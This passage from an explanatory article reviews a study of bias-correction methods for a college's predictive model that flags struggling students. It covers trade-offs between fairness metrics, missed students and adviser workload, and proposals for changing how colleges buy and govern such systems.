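The bias-score method estimates how much each prediction reflects a student's group and reverses the most affected predictions. It succeeded on equal opportunity, the measure the researchers used for sex. The model had needlessly flagged 3 per cent of successful women and 7 per cent of successful men, and after the adjustment it flagged almost none of either. The method did this by removing about two-thirds of all flags. The published rates imply that about 4,800 students were no longer flagged, and that roughly 3,400 of them did not complete.

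The model missed 84 per cent of struggling women, up from 56 per cent, and 73 per cent of struggling men, up from 41 per cent. The gap between the two rates also shrank, from 15 percentage points to 10. An auditor who looked only at gaps would see an improvement on both kinds of error, even though the model had stopped flagging thousands of students who needed help to advisers. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre.

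The method that equalised flag rates used a separate cut-off for each group. It caught far more struggling students than any other method, but it flagged about half of the college's students, including half of the international students who went on to succeed. The researchers calculate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks. Much of this result comes from their decision to flag half of each group. A target of 18 per cent, roughly the share flagged before any adjustment, would have kept the advisers' workload about the same, but they do not report results for one.

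Two methods widened the disparity between international students and other students because they treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already rated them as more likely to succeed. Among students with an estimated 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, one method removed flags from international students and flagged everyone else. This widened the gap in flag rates from 16 to 21 percentage points.

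The other method estimated how each student's prediction would change if she belonged to a different group. It altered 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students who were missed from 56 to 77 per cent. A flag at this college was supposed to bring an adviser's help, so the changes made struggling students less likely to be offered it. If a flag had instead taken money away, the changes would have favoured a group that was already doing well.

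The researchers then reran both methods, treating the lowest-rated group as disadvantaged. The first method removed flags from borderline domestic students, which halved the gap in flag rates to about 9 percentage points but raised the share of struggling domestic students missed from 44 to 50 per cent. The second changed nothing. McConvey and colleagues conclude that neither method can establish who is disadvantaged, and that a college has to decide this with its students and staff.

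A correction can be misplaced, as happened with the 42 students whose gender was non-binary or unknown. To favour them, the method that reversed borderline predictions flagged about 1,700 additional women and men. It removed the flags of only four of the 42, and the published rates imply that three of those four did not complete.

The remaining two methods did little. A single cut-off for everyone cannot close the gap between groups whose scores differ so much. Correcting the scores separately for each group changed 23 predictions when the groups were age bands, but none when they were based on sex or residency. The researchers also abandoned a seventh method, which worked only for two groups at a time and would have needed months of computing even then.

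The replica used in these tests may make different errors from the vendor's system, and some failures may come from the way the researchers adapted several methods to work without access to the model. But Opoku and colleagues also got poor results with a different method. Adjusting the finished scores reduced accuracy and left larger gaps by age, deprivation and disability than methods applied before training.

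The Ontario study could not test whether its model's scores were fair to low-income students. The model used funding source and first-generation status as inputs, but neither was suitable for checking fairness. The college had recorded first-generation status for only 47 per cent of students, and its funding categories mostly repeated the split between domestic and international students. A model that used door swipes would have the same problem with night workers, because all six methods require data on which group each student belongs to, and no register lists students who work at night. In the United States, separate cut-offs by race would also be open to legal challenge.

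### Changing what a flag is for

McConvey and colleagues recommend changes to how colleges buy and govern these systems, and to how much help colleges can offer, but they did not test these proposals. There is evidence from elsewhere for some similar ideas, but it seldom covers whether they make outcomes fairer.

The simplest change is to offer help to everyone, which removes both kinds of error because no student is flagged. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have 200 students, so each student would get less help unless the college hired more staff. McConvey and colleagues cite research by Lydia Liu and colleagues in which expanding the capacity to help did more good than improving the predictions. The Georgia State advising trial also suggests that well-staffed support works, though it did not test an offer to every student. An open offer may still reach students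 unequally, since a student who works five nights a week may have less time for tutoring than a classmate who needs it less.

Wisconsin's school-level list is a partial test of directing help to whole schools. On past records, it did nearly as well as individual scores. If a university instead put extra teaching into courses with high failure rates, the bar worker would benefit as long as the classes did not clash with her sleep or shifts. She would get no extra teaching if she were failing a course that most people pass.

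A university could also ask students what they need. Baylor's survey asked directly about money and work, and nearly all its first-years answered it, so collecting such answers is feasible. An answer such as "I work until one" is far more useful to an adviser than the student's bedtime. But students with severe depression may stop answering surveys, and others may hide money trouble if they think the answer could affect their funding. The university would have to make and keep a promise to use the answers only to offer help.

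Letting students opt out respects those who object to tracking, and some institutions already allow it. At the University of Missouri, students in the attendance trial could sign a paper sheet instead. But opting out can itself become a proxy for disadvantage. Suppose a dormitory houses 100 night workers and 900 other students, and half of the night workers and a tenth of the others refuse to share their door records. Of the 140 students without records, 36 per cent work nights, compared with 10 per cent of all residents. A model that treats the missing record as a feature would penalise students for refusing. If the university fills the gap with the average bedtime instead, the night workers who opted out look like everyone else, and those who are struggling become easier to miss.

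Limits on collection avoid this if the university stops recording the behaviour for everybody. Sleep estimates are a good candidate to drop because they improved the Chinese model so little. Information on income, disability and work is harder to give up because the university needs it to check the model's errors. Collecting less of everything would make the model less intrusive but its unfairness harder to see. A university could instead keep such information from the model and from advisers, and use it only for audits, as Baker and colleagues recommend for demographic data.

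Colleges that buy software could write audit rights into their contracts. McConvey and colleagues want vendors to disclose whose records they trained the model on and how they chose its features. They also want regular audits shared with student representatives, penalties when disparities exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained. They concede that such rights are often useless in practice. Vendors may cooperate only grudgingly, many colleges lack staff who can evaluate a model, and a single college has little bargaining power in a market dominated by a few companies.

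They also propose student boards with the authority to choose the fairness measure. A board could decide, for example, whether identifying more struggling students justifies flagging more students who don't need help, a choice otherwise hidden in a software setting. But students who work evenings, like the bar worker, are unlikely to have time for committee meetings, so a board could easily represent the students whom the model already serves well.
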